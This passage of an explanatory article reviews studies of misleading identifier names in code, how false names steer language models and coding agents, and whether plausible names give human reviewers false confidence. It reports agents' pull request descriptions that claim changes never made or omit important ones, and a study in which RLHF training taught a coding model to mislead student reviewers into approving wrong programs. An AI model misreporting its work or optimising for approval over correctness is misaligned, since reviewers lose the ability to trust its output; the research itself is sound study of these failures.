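Asking the model to check the names did not help. Guzmán Lorenzo tried a plain request and three prompts that asked for checking, running each three times, and the wrong names survived in all 12 runs. The strongest prompt warned that somebody might have planted false names and told the model to compare each one with the algorithm. The model spent about 53 seconds on the prompts that asked for checking, compared with 37 on the plain request.

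Changing the task worked much better. The table shows how many of five runs with the simulation still contained each wrong name.

| Request | `attraction` | `amplification` |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the code | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 | 3 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 0 |

None of the five fresh implementations of the route finder contained a wrong name. The fresh versions of both programs kept the main structure of the original algorithm, so the model had not avoided the wrong names by writing a different program.

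Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that a request to reconstruct code leads the model to work like a translator, who preserves the source and adds notes. Some users may want this because they are trying to recover the original names, right or wrong. That is a weaker justification for keeping wrong names in the runs where the prompt explicitly asked for names that matched the calculation.

The model kept even implausible wrong names, such as `combustion` for the repulsion and `invoice` for an estimate of distance. But when Guzmán Lorenzo replaced all the names in the simulation with engineering terms, the model corrected them in all five runs, perhaps because they so clearly belonged to another subject.

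The study has serious limits. It covers two programs and almost entirely one model, which newer models have overtaken. One person designed the tests, ran them and judged the comments while knowing which names were wrong. The main counts also include runs in which the model used both the wrong name and the correct one in its code.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary programming, where agents work on readable code. In Guzmán Lorenzo's early trials with readable code, the model corrected the wrong names every time, but these were single runs. In a later pilot, Guzmán Lorenzo gave new instances of two models reconstructed code that was now readable but still had wrong names alongside correct comments, and asked them to verify each name. The models pointed out wrong names in four of six runs but never fully corrected the code.

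Agents behave similarly with outdated instructions. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), an instruction file contained an instruction to report progress with `print`, although the project had since switched to a logging system. Claude Code typically mentioned the conflict in its final reply but still used `print` in the new code. Agents seem to detect and resolve conflicts in separate steps, and may stop after the first.

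### How often it happens

No published study appears to have compared how often names misdescribe what the code does in model-written and human-written code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) reviews earlier work on faults in model-written code and cites the 2022 study of Codex on names that indicate the wrong algorithm.

Some studies report naming problems without measuring whether names describe the code correctly. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports "invalid naming" in 83.4% of the Python snippets that models wrote in conversations with developers. The figure comes from automated analysis, and rules of this kind check a name's format. A linter may flag `total`, for instance, because its rules require a constant to be written as `TOTAL`. Improta and colleagues also used linters in their large comparison of human and AI code. They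 found that Qwen, one of the models they tested, often gave a variable inside a function a name that already had a meaning outside it, which can confuse readers. Format rules would accept a name like `remove_duplicates_keep_order` even if the function didn't keep the order.

The closest thing to a direct count of misleading names is a count of misleading pull request descriptions. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions that clearly did not match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Of the 432 faulty descriptions they sorted by hand, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made, and another 22% left out important changes.

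Agents' identifier names could be more or less accurate than their pull request descriptions. Gong and colleagues identified faulty descriptions using a score based on clues such as the description's length and the types of file it mentioned. In a hand-labelled sample, it detected only 55% of the faulty descriptions, so the true rate may be higher. The study had no human-written pull requests for comparison.

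Two studies that did include them measured text similarity. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally matched their changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better at describing individual commits and people were better at summarising whole pull requests. However, text similarity is a poor guide to whether a description is true, because opposite statements such as "keeps the order" and "does not keep the order" can share most of their words.

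A proper comparison would give agents and programmers the same tasks in the same projects, so nobody would have to guess who wrote what. One group of judges would see only each function's name and parameters and write down what they expected it to do, as in the list of claims for `get_user`. A second group would check those expectations by reading and running the code, without knowing who wrote it. Models' longer names might reveal who wrote the code, so the researchers would also need to test whether the judges could guess.

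The study should count false claims as well as false names. If each claim in a name had an independent 2% chance of being false, a name with two claims would be false about 4% of the time and a name with five claims almost 10% of the time. Models could then write more false names than people do because their names contain more claims, even if they were just as careful about each one.

The study would also have to be fairly large. Arnaoudova and colleagues' detector flagged at most 3% of methods in human-written programs. If the true rates were 3% for people and 5% for models, researchers would need about 1,500 functions from each to detect the difference four times out of five, and more if functions from the same project tended to share faults. They would also have to follow the functions for some months, because an initial count would miss names that later edits make false.

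## How names steer the models that read code

Coding agents now maintain code that other agents wrote. An agent misled by a false name may write new code that depends on it, as `user_exists` depended on `get_user`, and the next agent may then build on both. How often this happens depends partly on how much models rely on names when they can also see the code.

### One function under three sets of names

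Researchers study this with behaviour-preserving renaming, which changes the names in a function but not what it does. They show a model each version, and any consistent difference in its answers must come from the names. The example below adapts one from *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, by Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026).

```python
def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers):
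    mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
    return sum(abs(x - mean) for x in numbers) / len(numbers)

def func0(para0):
    var0 = sum(para0) / len(para0)
    return sum(abs(x - var0) for x in para0) / len(para0)

def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
    return sum(abs(x - even_count) for x in num) / len(num)
```

All three functions calculate the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean, so given 1, 2, 3 and 4 together, each returns 1. The first function has its original names, and the second has nearly meaningless placeholders. The third has names from an unrelated function that counts even and odd numbers. `sum` and `len` are built-in Python functions, so their names stay the same.

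If a model does worse with placeholders, it was getting useful information from the original names. If it does even worse with the false names, it may be relying on them even when the code contradicts them.

*How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier applied the same method to GraphCodeBERT, a small model that predates ChatGPT, retraining it on each renamed version of the code. When the model searched Java code for a function that fitted a description, its score fell from 70.4 to 17.4 with random strings as names and to 17.0 with shuffled names. Its score fell much less when it judged whether two pieces of code did the same thing, from 94.9 to 86.8 with random strings and 84.8 with shuffled names. Search depends more on names because it has to connect code with ordinary words, and most of the words in code are in the names.

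### Summarising code and predicting its output

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had four models summarise Python classes with descriptive names, such as one that implements Minesweeper, and Python solutions to programming contest problems. The models summarised the code first with its original names and then after the names were replaced. GPT-4o graded the summaries, including its own, and the table gives the scores out of 100 before and after the renaming.

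| Model | Classes | Contest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 | 73.4 → 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

GPT-4o recognised the Minesweeper game when the code had its original names, but without them it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Removing names did much less harm in the contest solutions, partly because their variable names were already short, with a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in the classes.

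The drop for classes is not necessarily a fault in the models. Sometimes no reader could tell what code is for without the names, as with the loop that could be updating either grades or salaries.

Predicting a function's output is different because the code and the input fully determine the answer. Le, Pham and colleagues tested output prediction on 37 of the more complex classes and 96 of the more complex contest solutions, using four kinds of replacement name. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged here over the same four models.

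| Names | Classes | Contest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Placeholders, such as `var1` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 81.1 | 87.2 |
| Strings that look alike, such as long rows of ones | 75.8 | 76.3 |

Every kind of renaming lowered the average, and the look-alike strings lowered it most. But those strings are a poor test of whether models need meaningful names. They are hard to tell apart, which was also Feitelson's objection to ciphered names, so some of the errors may come from mixing up variables. The other kinds of renaming lowered the average by between 2 and 9 points.

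*When Names Disappear* attributes the losses to memorisation. A model may have seen a program and its output during training, and the familiar names would then help it recall the output without working through the code. To test this, the researchers gave the programs new inputs with different correct outputs and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On the contest solutions, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9, 5 and 3 times, respectively.

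Names trigger some memorised answers, but this probably explains only part of the losses in accuracy. Misleading names removed most of GPT-4o's memorised answers on the contest solutions, yet its accuracy there fell only from 82.9% to 82.3%. On the classes, accuracy fell even though there were almost no memorised answers to lose.

### Answers that follow the false name

Shen and colleagues ran the fullest set of tests. They compared original names with similar names, placeholders and misleading names, which they took from a randomly chosen other function. Each model had to do one or more of four tasks:

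- decide whether a description fits a function;
- find the function that fits a description;
- summarise a function in one sentence;
- complete a function from its first lines.

The first three tasks used 600 functions from public projects. The completion task used short programming exercises without their written instructions, so the model had only the code. The search score is 100 if the right function always ranks first, and a search that ranks it second counts half. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

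| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Placeholder | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | GPT-3.5 | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Match | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Match | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Match | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Search | CodeBERT | 93.1 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| Search | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
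| Search | Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Complete | GPT-3.5 | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Complete | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| Complete | Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| Complete | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives GPT-3.5's matching score with placeholders as 71.5.)

Misleading names gave the lowest score in every row. They also gave the worst summaries, as measured by overlap in words and phrases with a human description. For the four larger models, this overlap score fell from 17.8–19.9 to 12.8–14.6.

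Placeholders did less harm than misleading names, and very little harm in the completion task. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names. This is fairly good evidence that a misleading name is worse for models than a meaningless one, at least in these tasks. The experiments on people did not settle that question.

The matching scores alone don't prove that models misunderstood the code. In most of the errors, models rejected correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of the correct descriptions when the code had its original names but only 39% when the names were misleading. A person might also hesitate to agree that "calculates the mean absolute deviation" describes a function called `even_odd_count`.

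Shen and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which each model had to choose between a description of the code and a description of the function that had supplied the false names. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

| Model | Original | Placeholder | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
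| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |

With placeholder names, three of the four models were right about 99% of the time, so they could recognise what the code did without meaningful names. With false names, the same models chose the wrong description in 21% to 27% of cases because the names misled them.

The summaries were also closer to the description of the function that had supplied the names than to an unrelated description, though they were closest to the correct one.

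The `even_odd_count` function shows what this can look like in practice. GPT-3.5 saw the first line and the line that calculates the average, and had to write the rest. With the original names and with placeholders, it finished the function correctly. With the false names, it wrote the equivalent of this:

```python
def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
    even_count = sum(1 for x in num if x % 2 == 0)
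    odd_count = len(num) - even_count
    return abs(even_count - odd_count)
```

The model overwrote the average with a count of even numbers, which made the existing line pointless. An agent that extends a badly named function could do the same, and the result would look tidy because the new code would match the function's name.

Function names had the most influence on the summaries. When Shen and colleagues changed a single identifier, the average summary score was 16.8 for a function name, 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable, even though the function's name appeared the fewest times. Developers in Avidan and Feitelson's study also said they got more from parameter names than from local variable names.

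### Remedies that only partly worked

Shen and colleagues then tried to make the models rely less on names when summarising code. In some prompts they included examples of renamed code with correct answers. In others they warned the model that the names might be wrong and told it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Both approaches recovered some of the lost performance, but a gap remained for every model, even with the two combined.

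They also trained three small models on code with placeholders. CodeT5's summary score for misleadingly named code rose from 11.7 to 15.0, but its score for normal code fell from 22.6 to 20.9. Training on an equal mix of normal and placeholder code avoided that drop, but raised the score for misleadingly named code only to 12.3.

These results don't rule out solving the problem through training. The three models were tiny by current standards, and Shen and colleagues never trained them on examples in which a misleading name contradicted the right answer.

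### When the code settles the question

In another experiment, names hardly mattered. Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type was clear from the surrounding code and asked three models to identify each one's type. For example, `total = []` creates a list whatever the variable is called.

| Variable's name | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
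| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

No difference from the original names was significant. Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when the nearby code is enough to determine the answer.

That is plausible, but another possible reason is that this experiment changed only one variable's name, whereas the main tests replaced nearly every name that the function defined. A single false name among many true ones may do little harm in other tasks too. That situation is also more common in real projects, so the large losses in the main tests are probably a poor guide to the damage from one bad name.

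### Results on newer models

All the models in Shen and colleagues' tests date from 2024 or earlier. The best evidence on newer models comes from *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), in which Chen, Yang and colleagues asked coding agents to fix 500 real bugs in well-known Python projects. In one version of the test, they renamed the files, classes and functions throughout each project, using other ordinary words. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" would become "Ledger" in every other name that contained it. They also used the new names in the bug reports.

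| Model | Bugs fixed | Average actions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% → 37.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% → 40.4% | 11 → 15 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% → 66.8% | 46 → 98 |

An action here is a step such as searching the project, opening a file or running a test. Renaming had a larger effect than rewording the bug report, reordering the code or rewriting the part near the bug. When the researchers made all four changes at once, the two models they analysed closely used more than 80% of their extra actions to find the relevant code. For one Django bug, the agent needed 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 after the changes, but it submitted the same fix both times.

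Losing familiar names may have hurt the agents more than losing meaningful ones. The projects are famous, and in a separate check the models could recall specific details of the fix, or of the files it changed, for more than 65% of the bugs. So Chen and colleagues tried all four changes on 110 bugs newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model fixed 17.3% of them with or without the changes, and took only 8% more actions with them. This supports their view that memory explains much of the original drop. But 17.3% is only about 19 bugs, so the test could easily have missed a drop of a few percentage points.

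*CTE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models predict the behaviour of simulated software, also suggests a modest effect. Renaming the identifiers lowered Kimi K2.5's score by 2.7 points, while two runs with the original names differed by 1.2 points.

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity, rather than its answers, reveals the role a variable plays, such as stepping through a loop. Its measure is the chance that a variable with the role gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Giving the variables neutral names lowered the measure by at most 0.017, to about 0.88. A comparison method that used only the names fell from 0.60 to 0.49. So models work out what a variable does from the code around it, although they could still use the other names and the comments.

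None of these studies repeats Shen and colleagues' most informative test, the choice between two descriptions, on a leading model from late 2026. Such a model would very likely make fewer mistakes on short functions. Its performance is harder to predict in a large project, where an agent sees many functions only as names in search results or calls.

### Models and people on the same code

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested seven small models on a task that 50 computer science students had done in an earlier study. The task was to predict the output of 20 functions, each under 15 lines, half in Python and half in JavaScript. Five of the models were usually wrong even with the original names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the other two models and the students.

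| Reader | Original | Meaningless | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Least experienced | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| Most experienced | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

Meaningless names made almost no difference to the two models, while misleading names lowered their scores by 11 to 12 points. The students' scores fell by only 2.4 points overall, and the most experienced group did better with misleading names than with the original ones. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experts rely more on the code's structure and less on its names.

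The human figures are too uncertain to support this. The paper calls the most experienced group experts, but they were undergraduates grouped by self-reported experience. Their percentages correspond to 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with misleading ones, a difference that could easily be chance. For all the students together, the margin of error on the change is about 12 points either way, so misleading names may have hurt them as much as they hurt the models. Professionals can follow names too, as the developers who misread `replaceChars` did.

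The study also looked for answers that were both wrong and confident, measuring confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own words. Misleading names did not generally make wrong answers more confident. Compared with meaningless names, they raised confidence on 24 tasks and lowered it on 26. Confident errors were most common, at 10% of answers, when the new names were especially far from the original meaning and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on the names. The rate was 5% when neither was true, but these figures come from only 8 and 10 confident errors.

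### Names in examples

Models also learn from code in the prompt. A programmer may paste in a similar function as an example, and many tools automatically add related code from the project. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the variable names in such examples affect the code a model writes.

The tasks were 362 contest problems and 1,427 functions from real Python projects. For each contest problem, the example was a correct solution to the same problem, so the model only had to recognise and reuse it. For each function, the examples were five related pieces of code from the same project. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's code passed the tests. The contest results are for Python.

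| Variable names in the examples | Contest problems | Real projects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5% | 37.9% |
| Concise and meaningful | 77.9% | 27.9% |
| Long and meaningful | 70.4% | 33.6% |
| Placeholders | 61.9% | 31.7% |
| Common but unrelated words | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| Three unrelated words joined | 53.6% | 26.8% |
| No example | 39.8% | 14.9% |

Each contest problem came with a correct answer, but bad names often stopped the model from using it. Removing the indentation from the examples lowered the score by less than a point, so names mattered far more than indentation. Unrelated words were worse than placeholders in both kinds of task, which fits Shen and colleagues' results. This was true even though the words followed Python's format conventions and placeholders such as `var0` carry no meaning.

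In the real projects, placeholders did better than concise, meaningful names. Another model had chosen the new names, and Li and colleagues found that its concise names differed more from the originals than its long ones did. Placeholders may have done better because new code has to fit the names the project uses. A model might copy a sensible-looking name that no longer exists in the project, but would be less likely to copy `var0`.

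Qwen2.5-32B was less sensitive to changed names than the smaller, weaker Qwen2.5-7B. The 32B model solved 98.6% of the Python contest problems with the original names, 93.1% with placeholders and 85.6% with common but unrelated words. The 7B model solved 86.5%, 63.0% and 60.5% in the same three conditions.

The study measured whether the new code worked, but did not check whether bad names in the examples led to bad names in the new code. It does show that false names in one function can harm other code, because a tool may use that function as an example.

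### When it makes sense to trust a name

Most names are roughly right, so a reader who ignored them would lose useful information. Shen and colleagues don't argue that models should do so.

*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit in a different setting, where five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, predicted numbers from tables of scientific data. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With only five example rows, correct column names raised the score by 0.34. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns cut the gain to 0.05. In simpler tasks built from physical formulas, four of the five models treated names as a sensible reader of code would, relying on them when the examples did not determine the answer and relying on them less as contradictory examples accumulated.

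How much a reader should trust a name depends on how well the reader understands the code. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 functions have false names, and a model misjudges whether a name fits its code 10% of the time. It will doubt 27 of the false names and 97 of the 970 true ones. The name is right in 97 of these 124 cases, or 78%, so the model should usually believe the name over its own reading of the code. If the model misjudges only 1% of the time, it will doubt about 30 false names and 10 true ones, so it should trust its own reading, which will be right about three times out of four.

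So trusting names can help a model that understands code poorly but hurt one that understands it well. Three of the models in Shen and colleagues' test chose the right description about 99% of the time without meaningful names, yet followed false names in about a quarter of cases. The comparison is rough, because choosing between two descriptions is easier than judging whether a name fits, but it suggests these models gave names too much weight.

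The policy also fails when false names are more common than usual. Someone looking for a bug is often reading code that doesn't do what its author intended, so the names there deserve less trust than names elsewhere. The same is true of a function that somebody has just changed without renaming it.

An agent that sees only the call `get_user(42)` has little evidence of what the function does except its name. Trusting the name is reasonable if a mistake would be easy to fix. If a mistake could add unwanted records to a database, it is worth opening the function to check, which takes one action.

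Names that imply the same thing can also make a mistake look better supported than it is. An agent that finds both `get_user` and `user_exists` in a project has two names that suggest looking up a user changes nothing. If an earlier agent wrote `user_exists` because it trusted the name `get_user`, the second name adds no evidence.

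## Whether plausible names give reviewers false confidence

In many projects, a person still has to approve an agent's pull request before it is merged. Suppose the request contains `remove_duplicates_keep_order`, the function that removes duplicates but loses the order. The name restates the task, the format is right and the code is one line long, so a busy reviewer might approve it. If the function were called `f`, the reviewer would have to work out what it does, and might then remember that Python sets ignore order.

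Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that reviewers can approve a change they only believe they understand, whereas programmers who write code by hand have to understand it to get it working. Fluent code adds to this risk, on Spinellis's account, because it looks right even when it is faulty. The argument draws on psychological research, such as the finding that people overestimate how well they could explain a can opener, but Spinellis offers no new data on code review and doesn't single out names.

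The hypothesis, applied to names, is that fluent names make reviewers more likely to approve code, whether or not the code is correct. This is broader than the claim that false names mislead people, as the names in `replaceChars` misled two of the developers in Avidan and Feitelson's study. If the hypothesis is true, even accurate names would make reviewers less alert to faults unrelated to the names.

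### Ability and willingness

A reviewer who starts to miss more defects may have become worse at telling good code from bad, or may simply have become more willing to approve. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in 1966, separates the two. It needs two figures:

- H, the hit rate, is the share of defective changes that the reviewer rejects.
- F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of correct changes that the reviewer rejects.

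The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(20%) is −0.842. The first measure, d′, is how well the reviewer can tell defective code from correct code, and is 0 for someone who guesses. The second, c, is how much evidence of a defect the reviewer wants before rejecting a change, so a reviewer with a higher c approves more readily. The formulas assume that correct and defective changes vary equally in how suspicious they look.

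A hypothetical reviewer who rejects 70% of defective changes and 20% of correct ones has a d′ of 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.37 and a c of −(0.524 − 0.842) / 2 = 0.16. The table compares this reviewer with two others who miss more defects.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Readier to approve | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Less able to tell | 57% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.17 |

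The second reviewer can tell good code from bad almost as well as the first, but requires much more evidence before rejecting anything. The third is about as strict as the first but only half as good at telling them apart.

If 20 of every 100 changes are defective, the original reviewer approves 70 changes, 6 of them defective. The reviewer who is readier to approve accepts 82, 10 of them defective, and the less able reviewer accepts about 65, 9 of them defective. So about one in eight of the changes that the last two approve is defective, compared with one in twelve for the original reviewer. Telling the readier reviewer to be stricter would solve the problem, but the same advice would lead the less able reviewer to block even more good code. That reviewer needs better tests or more time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies these measures to models that check other models' work, also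 points out that the two cases call for opposite remedies.

The hypothesis about fluent names predicts the second row, where c rises and d′ stays about the same. To test it, researchers need to know how often reviewers reject correct code and how often they reject defective code, but most available studies report only one of these rates or neither.

### Machine-generated names in decompiled code

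The closest direct evidence comes from security work. Compiling a program usually removes its variable names, so a decompiler, which turns the compiled program back into something like source code, has to use placeholders such as `a1` and `a2`. *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people understand such code better when a model called DIRTY suggests names and types for the variables. The 40 participants, 30 of them students, all had some experience working out what compiled programs do. Each answered two questions about each of four functions, with DIRTY's suggestions shown for randomly chosen functions.

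The participants clearly preferred DIRTY's names to the placeholders, but the names did not reliably help them. The odds of a correct answer were about 7% lower with DIRTY's names, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 40% lower to 45% higher. Answers took 26 seconds longer on average, give or take 33 seconds. These results are consistent with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

One question shows how wrong suggestions can do damage. The function `postorder` visits every point in a tree-shaped set of data and runs another function at each one. Its parameters are the tree, the function to run and some extra information, and participants had to match each parameter to its role. In Python, the important line of the two versions would look like this:

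```python
def postorder(a1, a2, a3):
    ...
    result = a2(a3, a1)

def postorder(t, e, cmp):
    ...
    result = e(cmp, t)
```

In both versions, the code calls the second parameter, so it must be the function. But programmers often use `cmp` for a function that compares two things, and DIRTY had given that name to the extra information. Almost everyone who saw the placeholders answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong (p = 0.01). Those who got it right typically said they had looked at how the code used each variable. One who got it wrong wrote that "the main giveaway is the naming".

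The two versions differed in types as well as names, so the types alone could have caused the mistakes that look like false confidence. The placeholder version correctly declared `a2` as a function, which nearly revealed the answer. DIRTY gave `a2` an uninformative type and declared `cmp` as a function instead.

A wrong name can also slow readers down without causing a mistake. In another function, DIRTY named a variable `ret`, short for "return", though the function never returns it. People who answered one question about this function correctly took over three and a half minutes longer with DIRTY's version. Yang and colleagues suspect that the name made readers check every return statement, though the researchers also blame a confusing type.

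The paper concludes that people who trusted the suggestions made more mistakes. For types, better ratings did go with slightly worse answers (a correlation of 0.10), but for names there was no significant relationship (p = 0.65). People could also underrate the suggestions. In a function called `twos_complement`, they did better with DIRTY's suggestions but often said that the types had hindered them.

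Yang and colleagues also report that people did slightly worse on functions where DIRTY's names were closer to the originals. The study covered only four functions, so DIRTY may just have happened to name the harder ones better.

DIRTY is a small specialised model from 2022, and a current language model would probably not have swapped the parameters of `postorder`. The participants answered questions and never had to approve or reject anything, so the study doesn't measure d′ or c. But it shows that people can like machine-generated names without understanding the code any better.

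### Names people make and names they accept

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied the same kind of work with general-purpose language models. They surveyed 153 people who had used such models this way, then tested 48 of them, half novices and half experts. Each participant analysed two compiled programs, one with a model's help and one without, and wrote an explanation of each, which the researchers scored from 0 to 8. With one click, participants could have the model summarise a function, rename it or rename its variables. Most of the available models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024.

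Participants who added more names, types and comments by hand tended to understand the program better (p = 0.01). The number that the model added had no such relationship (p = 0.34). Basque and colleagues suggest that people learn from naming because they have to decide what a function does before they can name it. A reader who accepts a model's name skips that step.

The causation could also be reversed, since people who understand a program better can name more of it. A count of names is also a poor measure of their quality. A participant could have the model rename dozens of unimportant variables in a minute, which would weaken any link between the count and understanding even if every name was right.

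The model's suggestions did seem to help when participants used them to name functions themselves. Participants who more often asked for a summary and then renamed the function, or had the model rename the variables and then chose the function's name, understood more per minute. A reviewer could copy this by deciding what a function should be called before looking at its name.

The models named well-known algorithms more accurately than other functions. For 13 functions that carry out such algorithms, the models' names had the right meaning 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people's names. (The paper calls this difference significant but reports a p-value of 0.4, so one of the two is presumably a mistake.) For the other 37 functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, not a significant difference. Recovering a lost name from compiled code is harder than naming readable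 code, so agents' names in ordinary projects should be right more often. But the pattern could still mislead reviewers, who may see a model name several familiar algorithms correctly and then trust its name for an unfamiliar function.

Ten of the 48 explanations written with a model's help described something incorrectly or described something that did not exist, and so did ten of the 48 written without help. If plausible names and summaries often created false confidence, the explanations written with help should have contained more errors, but the groups are small enough that a real difference of 15 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. In three of the ten cases with help, the participant reported a security flaw that the model had invented, but the false claim came from a feature for finding flaws, not from a name.

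With the models, novices nearly doubled their understanding per minute and reached the experts' level. Experts gained almost nothing, although many praised the features. One expert admitted relying on the model too much and said that "sometimes it caused me to miss important details".

### Trials in which people approved code

In *Does GitHub Copilot improve code quality?* (2024), GitHub reports a randomised trial of Copilot, its own AI coding tool. The company asked 202 experienced developers to write part of a web server, 104 with Copilot and 98 without. Reviewers then produced 1,293 reviews without knowing which code was written with Copilot. They were 5% more likely to approve the Copilot code and rated it 3.6% more readable.

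Developers with Copilot were also 53% more likely to pass all ten tests, so the reviewers may have approved more of their code because more of it worked, rather than because plausible names misled them. Separate approval rates for working and faulty code in each group would help to settle this. The readability result doesn't isolate the effect of names either, because the reviewers' checklist combined unclear identifiers with long lines, missing documentation, repeated code and other faults.

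In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did separate working code from faulty code. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers had noticed in a pilot study that people mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests, so they trained a small coding model by rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. Ten students then had up to ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

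After the training, the model's programs were correct hardly more often, but the students approved more of them. Their approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, so H, as defined above, fell from 70.4% to 52.1%.

The other published figures suggest that F probably stayed about the same. The overall approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the share of mistaken judgments by 14.4. If the students had simply become more lenient, they would also have rejected fewer correct programs, and approvals would have risen more than mistakes. If F did stay the same, d′ fell by about 0.48 and c rose by about 0.24, which means that the students became worse at telling right programs from wrong ones. They did not put in less effort, taking 558 seconds per program on average compared with 540 before the training.

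Names are unlikely to explain this. The trained model's wrong programs were less readable, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and they passed the simple tests that the students wrote. In one example, the untrained model put the main decision in a separate function called `check`, where the students easily found the error. The trained model wrote nested loops with no separate function, and the students resorted to tests that missed the error. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can mislead reviewers, but the code in this case did not mislead them by being fluent and readable.

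People can also become overconfident while writing code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. This result reflects the whole experience of working with an assistant, of which names are a small part.

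### What reviewers say about AI-written code

Surveys suggest developers are wary. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
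| Would pause the review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

61.1% of respondents said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests. BetaNews' *Developers don't trust AI-generated code* reports a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, in which 96% of developers did not trust AI-written code to work correctly. It also reports that 66% find that such code often looks correct but isn't reliable, though this figure seems to cover only less experienced developers.

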